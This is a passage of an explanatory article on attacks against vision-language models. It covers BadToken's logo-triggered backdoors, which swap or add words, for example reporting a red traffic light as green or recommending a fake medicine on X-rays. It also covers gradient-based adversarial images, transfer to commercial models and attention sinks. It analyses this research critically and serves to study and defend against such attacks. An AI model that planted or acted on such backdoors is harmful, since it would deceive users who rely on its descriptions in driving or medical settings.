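# Backdoor and hallucination attacks on vision-language models through tokens and attention sinks

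## How does a vision-language model read an image, and where can an attacker interfere?

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. A user supplies a photograph and an instruction such as "Describe the image in detail", and the model replies in text. Developers have built these models into assistants and customer-service tools, and researchers study their use in driving and medical diagnosis, where one wrong word about a traffic light or a scan could cause serious harm.

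Attackers can make that text depart from the picture by tampering with the model or the image. *BadToken* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) altered a model's weights so that a logo in the image changes or adds a few words in the answer. *Mirage in the Eyes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed only the image, with small alterations that concentrate the model's attention on a few tokens and make it hallucinate more. *BadToken* attacked LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, while *Mirage in the Eyes* attacked LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4, Shikra and the commercial models GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024.

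### From pixels to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector (a long list of numbers). To process images, most vision-language models add a vision encoder, which computes vectors of visual features from the image, and a projector, which maps those vectors into the language model's input space.

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for image processing in Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and computes a vector for each of the 4,096 patches. Averaging the vectors of neighbouring patches reduces the grid to 16 by 16. A linear projection (one matrix multiplication) then gives the 256 remaining vectors the same length as word vectors. These are the visual tokens. Each corresponds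 to an area of 56 by 56 pixels but also contains information that the encoder has mixed in from the rest of the image.

The visual tokens then join the text tokens in a single sequence. In Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), they enter the language model's context exactly as the vectors of words do. Yuan and colleagues condense the whole chain into one line, where y is the sequence of tokens in the answer:

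$$y = \mathrm{LLM}(\mathrm{projector}(\mathrm{encoder}(\text{image})),\ \text{instruction})$$

Some newer models depart from this basic design. In Qwen3-VL, from Alibaba's Qwen group, a small two-layer network merges each 2-by-2 block of features into one visual token, but the model also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them inside the first three layers of the language model (Qwen, 2025). *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models still start from a pretrained encoder, while Kimi K3 trains its own from scratch together with the language model. A few models have no encoder and pass projected image patches straight to the language model; *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) names Gemma 4 12B Unified and Inkling. LLaVA-1.5, the only model common to both attacks, follows the basic design, so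 results on it may not hold for these other designs.

Developers teach the combined model with triples of an image, an instruction and a reference answer. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$-\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid y_{<i},\ \text{image},\ \text{instruction}),$$

which means raising the probability of each reference token given the tokens before it. Nothing in this objective depends on whether the reference answer is true. If some of the answers are false in a systematic way, the model learns the falsehood by the same route as everything else, and backdoors exploit exactly this.

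### Attention as a fixed budget

Each layer of the language model updates every token's vector with information from other tokens, through an operation called self-attention. The layer multiplies each vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. The query of token i, compared with the key of token j, gives a score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here d is the length of the query vector. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

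$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The output for token i is then the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. A text token can attend to itself and to every token before it, including all the visual tokens.

Every weight is greater than zero, and because the denominator is the sum of all the numerators, the weights that token i assigns add up to one whatever the scores are. One token can therefore gain a larger share of the attention only if others lose some of theirs.

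Take four tokens with the scores 4, 1, 1 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7, 2.7 and 2.7, with a total of 62.8, so the first token receives about 87% of the attention and the others 4.3% each. If the first score rises to 6, its share becomes 98% and the others drop to 0.7% each, although their own scores have not moved. Suppose these three were visual tokens. The picture would then contribute very little through this particular operation. (A real model has many layers, each with several attention operations side by side, and a large weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero adds little, so a single weight of this kind proves nothing about the answer.)

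An attention map shows the weights in a grid, with one row for each token that attends and one column for each token that receives attention. A token that draws heavy attention from all later tokens appears as a bright column. It is called an attention sink if its meaning does not warrant that attention.

### Writing the answer, and getting it wrong

After the last layer, the model converts the vector of the latest token into a score for every entry in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns those scores into probabilities. A decoding rule then picks the next token. Greedy search takes the most probable token, beam search keeps and compares several candidate continuations, and nucleus sampling draws at random from the most probable tokens. The model appends the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the process until it produces an end marker.

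An attacker can change a word with a small shift in probability if that shift makes the second most likely word the most likely one. Each generated token also becomes context for all later ones, so an early error can lead to errors in the rest of the answer.

A hallucination is a statement about an object, an attribute or a relation that the image does not support. A caption that mentions a bench where there is none has a wrong object. In examples from *GLSim* (2025), "a red car" is a wrong attribute when the car is blue, and a cat "sitting on a table" is a wrong relation when the cat is under the table. Papers define these categories differently, so their counts of "attribute errors" are hard to compare. *HalLoc* (2025) treats the relative position of two objects as a relation, whereas *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) counts a cup wrongly placed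 on a table as an attribute error. *HalLoc* also adds a fourth type, a wrong description of the scene as a whole.

Models hallucinate even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues review the usual explanations, including language habits that override weak visual evidence (models tend to describe bananas as yellow) and training data in which certain objects nearly always appear together. An attack that aims to increase hallucination therefore has to raise it above the model's normal rate, which is already above zero.

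### Backdoors and adversarial images

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that makes a model give the attacker's answer when the input contains a trigger, and otherwise answer as a clean model would. The attacker plants it in advance by altering the model's weights or its training data. In *BadToken*, the default trigger is a 30 by 30 pixel logo in the lower right corner of the image. If the attack is done well, a buyer who tests the model on images without the logo should notice nothing.

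NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or modifies training samples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the parameters directly. Its taxonomy describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data, to plant the backdoor, and test data, to present the trigger.

An adversarial image works on a model that nobody has tampered with. The weights stay as they are, and the attacker alters the pixels at the time of use:

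$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \delta, \qquad |\delta_p| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every pixel value } p$$

The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows a value of 120 to become anything from 112 to 128, a change of up to about 3% of the brightness range. But an image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 of these values, and the attacker can choose whether to raise or lower each one.

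Gradients supply the directions. The attacker writes down a loss, a number that falls as the model's behaviour comes closer to the aim, and computes how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each pixel value. This is the calculus of ordinary training, carried back one stage further, through the language model, the projector and the encoder to the image itself. Wang and colleagues use the standard update, with g for the gradient and γ for the step size:

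$$x_{\text{adv}} \leftarrow x_{\text{adv}} - \gamma \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g)$$

The attacker moves every pixel value by the same small amount in whichever direction lowers the loss, cuts back any change that exceeds the limit ε, and repeats. Wang and colleagues ran their attack with ε set to 2/255, 5/255 and 8/255. NIST notes that gradient methods apply directly to images because pixel values vary continuously. Text is harder to attack this way because a word can't be moved by 1/255 towards another word.

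An attacker usually has to compute an adversarial change separately for each picture, but a backdoor trigger, once planted, should work on many pictures without further computation. NIST describes a middle case, universal perturbations, which fool image classifiers on most pictures they are added to.

### What the attacker has to know

Computing gradients requires white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model, including its weights. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access lies in between, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Without white-box access, an attacker can estimate the gradients from many queries. NIST reports that recent methods against image classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

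An attacker can also use transfer, which means computing the altered image on a surrogate model whose weights anyone can download, then sending it to the target. This can work because different models learn partly similar features and many rely on the same few families of pretrained encoder. Wang and colleagues assume white-box access to a surrogate and black-box access to the target.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested whether adversarial images made using open models also work against current commercial systems. They used five open models as surrogates, including three versions of CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions. They altered each source image in 300 steps of 1/255, within a budget of 16/255, to bring its features on the surrogates close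 to those of a different, target image. They then asked the commercial models to describe the altered image briefly, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the description matched that of the target image. Across six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, it matched for an average of 75.0% of 1,000 image pairs. Across five newer models, tested in August 2026, the average was 66.7%, ranging from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

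So attacks can transfer to closed models in 2026, but success depends heavily on the method. An older technique with the same surrogates and budget succeeded on 0.1% of pairs across the first six models. The budget was also twice the largest that Wang and colleagues used, and the aim was to make the model describe another picture. These results therefore don't establish that attention-sink attacks also transfer.

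### Four points of entry

An attacker can first interfere in the training data. The attacker must control some of the image–text pairs that a developer will collect, but needs no access to the developer's computers. NIST describes one way to do this. Publishers often distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. However, the attacker cannot steer the rest of the training or check the result before release. For a backdoor to work, the finished model must also receive an image containing the trigger.

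An attacker who publishes model weights has more freedom, but must control the parameters until publication and then depends on people downloading the file. Yuan and colleagues assume that this attacker is a malicious developer or service provider who can freely choose the trigger and the false words but does not know what tasks or instructions users will give the model. The attacker does not need the original training data, since Lyu (2025) planted backdoors in vision-language models without it in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*. However, users have the weights and can inspect them or train them further.

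Customers of a hosted model lose that safeguard because they see only the answers. A dishonest host controls training, weights and operation. Fine-tuning as a service, in which a customer hands over data and a company adapts the model to it, creates much the same dependence, and *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) assumes an attacker who controls that entire process. If the host is honest, an outsider with only a customer account cannot change the weights that other customers use and is limited to queries and transferred images.

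Attacking through an uploaded image requires the least access, since the attacker only has to control the pixels of one picture and get it in front of the model. Wang and colleagues point to assistants, customer service and document analysis, all of which accept files from users. The threat is greatest when one party supplies the picture and another relies on the model's text, as when a company's software processes documents from strangers. If the attacker is the only person who reads the answer, nobody is deceived. Attacking through a camera is harder because a printed pattern has to keep working as the angle, distance and light change. An image can also carry a backdoor's trigger, and Yuan and colleagues chose logos and watermarks as triggers because they are easy to deploy in the real world.

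## How does a token-level backdoor change single words in an answer?

BadToken's attacker either publishes a model's weights or hosts the model, and first has to attract users. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attacker could claim record scores on a public site such as Hugging Face, or sell cheap access through a hosting platform. The trigger is a kind of logo or watermark that many ordinary pictures already contain, so a user can set off the backdoor by accident. Yuan and colleagues rule out text triggers because an attacker can't insert a rare word into another user's instruction.

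Most earlier backdoors in vision-language models produced the same sentence for every triggered image, or inserted a fixed sentence at a random point in the answer. Users may notice the repetition and stop using the model. BadToken is designed to change only a word or phrase in the answer.

### Substitution and addition

For token substitution, the attacker picks a source word s, a target word t and a trigger e. Let f be the clean model, f* the backdoored one, m the image, I the instruction and y = f(m, I) the clean model's answer. The intended behaviour is then

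$$f^*(m, I) = y$$

$$f^*(\mu(m,e), I) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } s \notin y \\ \mathrm{rep}(y, s, t) & \text{if } s \in y \end{cases}$$

where μ(m, e) is the image with the trigger in it and rep replaces the source word with the target word.

For example, a backdoor could use "red" as the source word, "green" as the target word and a speed-limit sign as the trigger. When asked about a red traffic light with no sign in view, the clean and backdoored models both answer that it is red. If the sign is in view, the backdoored model answers that the light is green. If the light really is green, the clean answer doesn't contain "red", so the backdoored model still answers correctly even with the sign in view. The same is true for an empty road with a sign beside it. The backdoor can make the model report a red light as green but never the reverse, so a tester who only tries the sign with green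 lights won't detect it.

The rule applies to words, whatever they refer to, so taken literally it would also change the color of a red car mentioned in the same answer. Example captions from Yuan and colleagues show this literal substitution. In one, an apple tree becomes an "elephant tree filled with ripe elephants". In another, a bird becomes "a large airplane, possibly a heron or a crane" that spreads its wings. A reader can tell that these captions are wrong without seeing the picture, but swapping red and green is more dangerous because the sentence stays plausible.

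Token addition has no source word. The attacker chooses a phrase t, and the model should attach it to the normal answer at a fixed position whenever the trigger appears:

$$f^*(\mu(m,e), I) = y \oplus t$$

Yuan and colleagues tried five such phrases: an invitation to visit a website, the word "Wrong:" in front of the answer, a gloomy remark about the world, a closing statement that everything above is wrong, and the claim that Michael Jordan is the greatest football player.

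### Which examples teach the rule

The training images come from MSCOCO, a public collection of captioned photographs. To plant a swap from "dog" to "cat", Yuan and colleagues took 1,000 images whose captions mention a dog (the "positive shadow dataset") and another 1,000 at random (the "negative shadow dataset"). The clean model then wrote a detailed caption for every image. Because these captions are in the model's own style, training on them shouldn't change how it normally writes.

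Each image serves twice, once with the trigger and once without:

| Image | Without the logo | With the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Caption mentions a dog | Normal caption | "cat" in place of "dog" |
| Random image | Normal caption | Normal caption |

Three of the four cells use normal captions to keep the model from learning a simpler rule. If every training image had the logo, the model could learn to write "cat" for "dog" everywhere. If the logo appeared only on images of dogs, the model could learn to mention a cat whenever the logo is present. Only a model that responds to the logo and the source word together can fit all four cells.

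Yuan and colleagues don't mention any filter that keeps dogs out of the random images, so a few may show a dog and a logo with a caption that still says "dog", which would slightly weaken what the model learns. A more important gap is that their tests of substitution cover images with the source word and the trigger, and the same images without the trigger, but never images with the trigger and without the source word. Half of the definition is therefore untested, and we don't know whether a photograph of an empty beach with the logo in the corner would get its normal caption, as it should, or one that mentions a cat.

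Token addition needs no such contrast, since the phrase should follow every triggered image. Yuan and colleagues used 2,000 images and no negative set.

### The three losses

Training minimises the sum of three terms. The effectiveness loss covers the right-hand column of the table. It rewards the altered caption y* on the positive images D⁺ and the normal caption y on the negative images D⁻, all with the trigger:

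$$L_{bd} = -\sum_{m \in D^+} \sum_j \log P(y^*_j \mid y^*_{<j}, \mu(m,e), I) \; - \sum_{m \in D^-} \sum_j \log P(y_j \mid y_{<j}, \mu(m,e), I)$$

The clean loss covers the left-hand column, with the same images and no trigger:

$$L_{cl} = -\sum_{m \in D^+ \cup D^-} \sum_j \log P(y_j \mid y_{<j}, m, I)$$

The embedding loss guards against a side effect. BadToken trains the vision encoder and the projector along with the language model, and if the visual tokens drift, the language model may no longer make sense of them. Yuan and colleagues therefore keep a frozen copy of the clean encoder and projector and reward similarity to the copy's output:

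$$L_{emb} = -\sum_{m} \mathrm{sim}\big(\Lambda(\Phi(m)),\ \hat\Lambda(\hat\Phi(m))\big)$$

Here Φ is the encoder, Λ the projector, the hats mark the frozen copies, and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The sum runs over clean images only, so the visual tokens of triggered images remain free to move. The total is

$$L_{total} = \alpha \cdot L_{bd} + (1-\alpha) \cdot L_{cl} + \beta \cdot L_{emb}$$

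with α = 0.5 and β = 1 by default. Training makes three passes over the data and uses LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices in place of the full weights.

These formulas don't specify which word the attacker wants to change, but the model learns which one during training. Suppose the clean caption is "A dog lies on the sofa" and the target is "A cat lies on the sofa". The probabilities below are invented examples of what the model might assign to each target word, given the preceding words, before backdoor training starts.

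| Target word | Invented probability | Loss (−log P) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| cat | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| lies | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| on | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| the | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| sofa | 0.85 | 0.16 |

The total loss is 5.20, and "cat" accounts for 89% of it. Raising the probability of "cat" to 0.9 would lower the loss by 4.50, to 0.70, while predicting the other five words perfectly would lower it by only 0.59. The gradient therefore mainly raises the probability of "cat", and the other words hardly need to change because the clean model generated them.

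The share shrinks in longer texts. In a caption of 100 tokens, with the other 99 at a probability of 0.9 each, "cat" would account for about 31% of the loss. BadToken has no correction for this. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *TokenSwap*, do correct for it in a related backdoor, which exchanges the subject and the object of a sentence when the trigger appears. They multiply the loss of each exchanged word by

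$$1 + a\,(1-p)^{g}$$

where p is the probability that the model currently gives the word and a and g are positive constants. The less likely the model finds the word, the more it counts. On Qwen2.5-VL, a model of 2025, this raised success from 45% with the plain loss to 73%. On LLaVA-1.5 the gain was smaller, from 79% to 85%. The exchanged words also differ from picture to picture, which makes this behaviour harder to learn than a fixed swap of "dog" for "cat", so the plain loss may cost BadToken less than these numbers suggest.

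### What happens when one part is missing

Yuan and colleagues removed the losses one at a time, and in a separate run froze the vision encoder. These are the shares of test images on which the backdoor fired in LLaVA-1.5, with "dog" to "cat" as the substitution and the website invitation as the addition:

| Training | Substitution, with trigger | Substitution, no trigger | Addition, with trigger | Addition, no trigger |
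|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 98% | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| No effectiveness loss | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| No clean loss | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| No embedding loss | 97% | 2% | 100% | 1% |
| Vision encoder frozen | 26% | 1% | 48% | 0% |

Without the clean loss, every training image carries the logo, so the model doesn't learn to change its answers only when the logo is present. It writes "cat" for "dog" on 90% of clean images and adds the phrase to all of them, which any buyer would notice.

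Removing the embedding loss has no clear effect on whether the backdoor fires, but it makes clean captions worse under substitution. Their score for overlap with reference captions (BLEU-4, explained below) drops from 5.63 to 1.37. For addition, the score drops only from 3.41 to 3.12. Too strong an embedding loss reduces the backdoor's success rate, to 83% for substitution and 88% for addition at β = 4, presumably because the encoder can no longer change enough to detect the logo.

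Like the clean loss, more data helps the model limit the substitution to triggered images. With a shadow dataset of only 500 images, the model made the substitution on 45% of triggered images and 35% of clean ones, so it had barely learned to depend on the trigger. With 1,000 images, the rates were 97% and 3%.

BadToken's drop to 26% with a frozen encoder is harder to interpret. A logo of 30 by 30 pixels may leave only a faint trace in the features of CLIP, the usual encoder. In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that visual triggers are harder to plant than textual ones because developers usually freeze the encoder. But freezing it did not stop the attack in the benchmark *BackdoorVLM* (2025). With the encoder of LLaVA-1.5 frozen and LoRA applied to the rest, ordinary training on poisoned examples taught the model to write "banana" for "car" on 82.3%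 of triggered images and on none of the clean ones. That trigger was also 30 by 30 pixels, but it was a patch of random noise, which may stand out more than a logo. So the drop to 26% probably reflects BadToken's trigger and settings, and a frozen encoder is not a reliable protection.

### Results on LLaVA-1.5

For each behaviour, Yuan and colleagues tested 100 images with requests for a caption and another 100 with short questions. For substitution they checked by hand that the target object wasn't in the picture. The attack success rates on LLaVA-1.5 were:

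| Behaviour | Captions | Short questions |
|---|---|---|
| dog → cat | 98% | 90% |
| bird → airplane | 96% | 73% |
| cat → pig | 100% | 87% |
| car → ship | 95% | 39% |
| apple → elephant | 98% | 37% |
| **Average, substitution** | **97.4%** | **65.2%** |
| Website invitation | 100% | 31% |
| "Wrong:" before the answer | 100% | 46% |
| Gloomy remark | 99% | 25% |
| Closing denial | 100% | 16% |
| False claim about a sportsman | 99% | 23% |
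| **Average, addition** | **99.6%** | **28.2%** |

On clean images the backdoor fired in 1% of captions on average for substitution and never for addition.

With 100 images, an observed rate of 98% is compatible with a true rate of about 93% to 99%, so the differences between the caption results mean very little. Yuan and colleagues extended the test to 1,000 images for the default substitution and addition. Substitution succeeded 99.8% of the time, and clean images triggered it in 0.9% of cases. Addition succeeded 99.9% of the time, and clean images never triggered it. The high success on captions is unlikely to be due to a small sample, but the other comparisons rest on 100 images each.

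Yuan and colleagues attribute the weaker results on questions to answer length, since a long phrase fits badly after a short reply. That may be part of the reason, because after a few words the model is very likely to stop, and a suffix has to overcome that. But answer length can't hinder a prefix, which comes before the answer, and "Wrong:" still reached only 46%. The training data may be another reason. By default, Yuan and colleagues planted the backdoor with image descriptions and the single instruction "Describe the image in detail", so short questions were a new task for the backdoor. One of their goals was for it to work across tasks and with any user instruction, but at least for addition, it doesn't.

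The backdoor still worked when the request for a caption was reworded. With three other wordings, such as a request for an "emotionally resonant caption", substitution succeeded on 95% to 99% of images and addition succeeded on all of them. Under these wordings, substitution also occurred on up to 8% of clean images, compared with 1% under the original wording.

The attack worked about equally well whether or not the replacement word was related to the original. Replacing "dog" with "wolf", "elephant", "bear", "tree" or "desk" succeeded on 97% to 99% of images. An attacker could also build three substitutions into one model, each with its own trigger (a logo, a watermark and a patch), and these succeeded on 89% to 99% of images.

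The patch, watermark and logo triggers all worked on at least 94% of images. Faint noise over the whole picture, limited to 16/255 per pixel value, did much worse. The substitution attack activated on 80% of images with the noise but also on 56% without it, and the addition attack activated on 41% with it and 35% without it. The model barely distinguished images with the noise from those without it. BadToken's triggers work because the encoder can detect them, which means people can see them too.

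### Does the rest of the answer stay the same?

For BadToken to be stealthy as claimed, the model should perform normally without the trigger and change only the chosen words when the trigger is present.

For the first part, Yuan and colleagues compared the model's clean answers with reference answers by GPT-4o. They used BLEU-4, which counts shared runs of up to four words, and ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Averaged over the five substitutions on LLaVA-1.5, the BLEU-4 score for captions fell from 5.96 in the clean model to 5.32 in the backdoored one, and ROUGE-L fell from 30.95 to 30.15. These losses are small, but the scores measure wording shared with GPT-4o's answers, and one wrong object in a caption would lower them very little.

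The evidence that the rest of the answer stays the same is weaker. Yuan and colleagues compared the backdoored model's answers to the same picture with and without the trigger. In captions, the similarity averaged about 0.74 for substitution and 0.80 for addition, which they regard as high. However, a model trained without the effectiveness loss has no working backdoor, and its captions with and without the logo had a similarity of 0.92. The backdoored model's similarity was 0.76 in the same "dog" to "cat" setting. Part of that gap must come from the swapped word, but the examples Yuan and colleagues print show other changes too.

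For a picture of sliced carrots on a cutting board, the clean caption describes carrots. With "Wrong:" as the added prefix, the caption goes on to describe a peeled orange. With the false claim about Michael Jordan, it describes slices of orange and a small puddle of orange juice. By the definition of token addition, everything before the added phrase should match the clean caption. In the "dog" to "cat" example, a dog without a hat becomes a cat with a yellow bandana, and the bench becomes a wooden deck. The two captions for "car" to "ship" don't seem to belong to the same picture, since one describes a busy city street and the other a woman with skis in a snowy parking lot. That may be a mistake in the figure.

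The example for "cat" to "pig" contains a stranger error. Both captions have bottles "spigtered" around the kitchen and an object "lopiged" near the edge of the picture, where "pig" has replaced the letters "cat" in "scattered" and "located". The most likely source is a crude search-and-replace in the training captions, which the model then imitated. The caption labelled as clean has the same errors, which is odd because an untampered LLaVA would be very unlikely to write them. Either the backdoored model wrote that caption too, which would mean the damage also affects images without the trigger, or someone made an editing mistake in the figure. If the model really writes this way, an attentive buyer will notice. The backdoor's firing rate on clean images can still be low, because it counts only the intended swap and not these misspellings.

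### MiniGPT and Qwen2-VL

Yuan and colleagues repeated the main tests on a second model. They call it MiniGPT-v2, built on Llama 2, when describing the set-up, but the heading and discussion of the results refer to MiniGPT-4, which is a different model. It isn't clear which one they attacked. The success rates for captions were 90.2% for substitution and 81.8% for addition, falling to 64.8% and 47% for short questions.

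They also take this test as evidence that the backdoor preserves the model's usefulness, but the scores can't support that. In the substitution tests, the clean model's captions scored 0.04 on BLEU-4 and 13.78 on ROUGE-L, and after the backdoor training the scores rose to 3.27 and 30.84. Since a backdoor doesn't make a model better at describing pictures, the clean model probably wrote very short or oddly formatted captions under the test instruction, and the training taught it to write long ones. The baseline is so low that the backdoor could have done real damage without lowering the score.

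The results are cleaner on Qwen2-VL, from 2024, the newest model on which Yuan and colleagues report results. One substitution succeeded on 92% of images with the trigger and one addition on 95%, while the backdoor fired on 2% and 0% of clean images, respectively. The clean and backdoored models scored nearly the same against the reference captions (31.40 and 31.27 on ROUGE-L for substitution).

### The comparison with other attacks

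Yuan and colleagues also ran four earlier attacks on LLaVA-1.5 with the same two aims:

| Attack | Substitution | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 42% | 56% |
| BadEncoder | 8% | 0% |
| CBA | 52% | 43% |
| AnyDoor | 56% | 62% |
| BadToken | 98% | 100% |

BadNets, the standard baseline, stamps a trigger on some training images, changes their labels and trains the model as usual. CBA combines a trigger in the image with one in the text, here a red square and the word "perhaps". BadEncoder alters only the vision encoder. AnyDoor optimises a pattern to add to the image, without changing the model's weights.

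Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that none of these attacks was designed to change one word and keep the rest, and they adapted each one. For BadEncoder, which ties triggered images to a reference picture, they used pictures of cats for substitution and a picture of the written phrase for addition. A method that moves an image's features towards "cat" cannot edit a sentence, so BadEncoder's scores of 8% and 0% are evidence only that it is unsuited to this task.

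BadNets is the fairest comparison because it can learn from the same altered captions. But Yuan and colleagues poisoned only a tenth of the shadow dataset for it, whereas BadToken trains on every image both with and without the trigger. This difference may explain some of BadToken's lead. The BadNets result for substitution also looks unreliable. Its caption scores (6.35 and 30.99) and similarity (0.7477) are identical to those of a BadToken run with α = 0.1, for which Yuan and colleagues report a success rate of 92%. Two different attacks are unlikely to match exactly on all three numbers. In the test of fine-tuning as a defence, the caption scores and similarities for addition also match those from the test of dataset size in all three rows. These may be copying errors, and the main results don't depend on them, but they are a reason not to rely on the margin over BadNets.

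### A traffic light and a chest X-ray

Yuan and colleagues ran two small trials to show what the attack could do in practice. The driving trial used 50 photographs of red traffic lights from a 2016 traffic-sign recognition competition. The trigger was a sign for a speed limit of 50. The backdoored model reported a green light in all 50 triggered images and in none of the clean ones.

A perfect score on 50 images is compatible with a true rate as low as about 93%, which would still be serious. The trial has larger limits than its sample size. The model answered a question about a still picture, and no driving system acted on its answer. Yuan and colleagues used the same photographs with and without the sign, so they presumably added it digitally. If so, the trial doesn't cover distance, glare or a sign seen from the side. All the lights were red, so the trial also doesn't show how the model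 behaves when the sign appears without a red light.

The medical trial used token addition. The trigger was the letter "L" that marks the left side on many X-rays, and the added sentence recommended a made-up medicine called "badtoken". Yuan and colleagues trained on 2,000 chest X-rays, each with a diagnosis written by GPT-4. The sentence appeared for 49 of 50 triggered images and for one clean image. In the printed example, the backdoor again changes more than it should. The clean answer reports no fractures, a normal heart and a normal chest overall. The backdoored answer adds the medicine and omits these findings, apart from a remark that the lungs look clear.

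This attacker had to know that the customers would be reading X-rays, which the general threat model rules out.

Both triggers are common objects, so an attacker doesn't need access to the road or the hospital to place them, but this also makes the backdoor easier to discover. A company that tests its model in a city will come across many signs for a speed limit of 50, some of them near red lights, and a hospital that tries the model on its own X-rays will often see the same medicine. To keep the backdoor hidden during such tests, an attacker needs a rarer trigger and a way to get it in front of the camera.

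### A re-run, and newer models

*BackdoorVLM* independently tests BadToken's losses. The test used LLaVA-1.5 and the published loss weights, but different data and a different trigger. The training set had about 20,000 clean examples and 1,000 poisoned ones, and the trigger was a noise patch at a random place in the image. The model replaced "car" with "banana" on 25.7% of triggered images and also on 20.3% of clean ones. Its score on a standard set of questions about images fell from 76.7 before tampering to 65.1.

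This apparent failure to replicate BadToken seems to come mostly from applying LoRA to the whole model under the benchmark's settings. The researchers also trained the same model without BadToken's special losses, and with LoRA on all parts the backdoor still failed, firing on 21.1% of triggered images and 12.8% of clean ones. Full training of all parameters reached 77.1%, and LoRA with a frozen encoder reached the 82.3% mentioned above, both without any firing on clean images. BadToken's losses therefore don't seem to have caused the problem or fixed it. They did work for a simpler behaviour, a fixed refusal, which appeared on 99.9% of triggered images. So the model had learned to recognise the patch, but not to change one word only when the patch was present.

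The re-run therefore weakens the case for the particular method but not for the central idea. Attackers can plant a word swap in LLaVA-1.5, apparently with ordinary training and enough poisoned data. But Yuan and colleagues' near-perfect rates depend on details that didn't carry over to another laboratory's set-up. A single re-run with a different trigger, word pair and dataset can't show which details those are.

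The evidence for newer models is indirect. *BackdoorVLM* also tests Qwen2.5-VL, but its attacker can poison only about 1% of the training data and cannot control the training. With a small noise patch as the trigger, the model wrote "banana" for "car" on 19.9% of triggered images and 7.9% of clean ones, and it never appended the target sentence. A cartoon blended faintly into the whole image worked better, with success rates of 36.3% for the swap and 29.9% for the sentence. On LLaVA-1.5, the same blended cartoon reached 70.2% and 93.5%. The newer model may resist visual triggers better, or it may only need more poisoned examples. On LLaVA-1.5, increasing the poisoned share from 1% to about 5% raised the small patch's success rate from 17.1% to 71.7% for the swap and from 0% to 98.3% for the sentence.

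An attacker with full control of the training, as in BadToken, could presumably do better than 1% poisoning allows. Zhang and colleagues' result on Qwen2.5-VL suggests this too. With full control of the training, they reached 73% when exchanging subject and object, which also requires changing a few words according to what the answer contains. They didn't include BadToken among the attacks they compared, and *BackdoorVLM* applied BadToken's losses only to LLaVA-1.5. *Under the Skin* also covers InternVL-3 and Gemma-3, but its attack starts from a backdoor already planted through text.

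## What are attention sinks, and do they cause hallucination?

Unlike BadToken, the attack in *Mirage in the Eyes* does not change the model's weights. It exploits Wang and colleagues' observation that hallucinations in ordinary models tend to follow attention sinks. If sinks cause hallucination, producing more of them should increase it. But if the two only occur together, an attack that produces sinks may not increase hallucination, or may do so for some other reason.

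### Why sinks form

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of sinks. The idea goes back to 2023, when Xiao and colleagues were trying to make language models process long streams of text efficiently. They noticed that the first few tokens received heavy attention from later ones, although those first tokens seemed to matter little for what the model wrote.

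The usual explanation of attention sinks starts with softmax, which makes each token's attention weights add up to one. When nothing earlier in the sequence is relevant to a token, the layer still has to distribute all of that token's attention. The surplus affects the output least when it goes to a token with a very small value vector.

Suppose one head (one of a layer's parallel attention operations) puts 95% of its attention on a sink token whose value vector is close to zero and spreads the other 5% over ordinary tokens. Its output is then about a twentieth of its normal size. The layer adds this output to the attending token's existing vector, so the head has almost no effect on that vector.

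The first token is well placed to be an attention sink because every later token can attend to it. Su and colleagues report that in LLaMA and other common language models, the first token often receives the highest attention in 98% of heads. By their definition, a sink must also contribute little information, so the visual tokens that show a dog aren't sinks when the model writes "dog".

Sinks may be useful. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, cite researchers who argue that sinks keep the vectors of different tokens from blending together too much.

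### Massive activations

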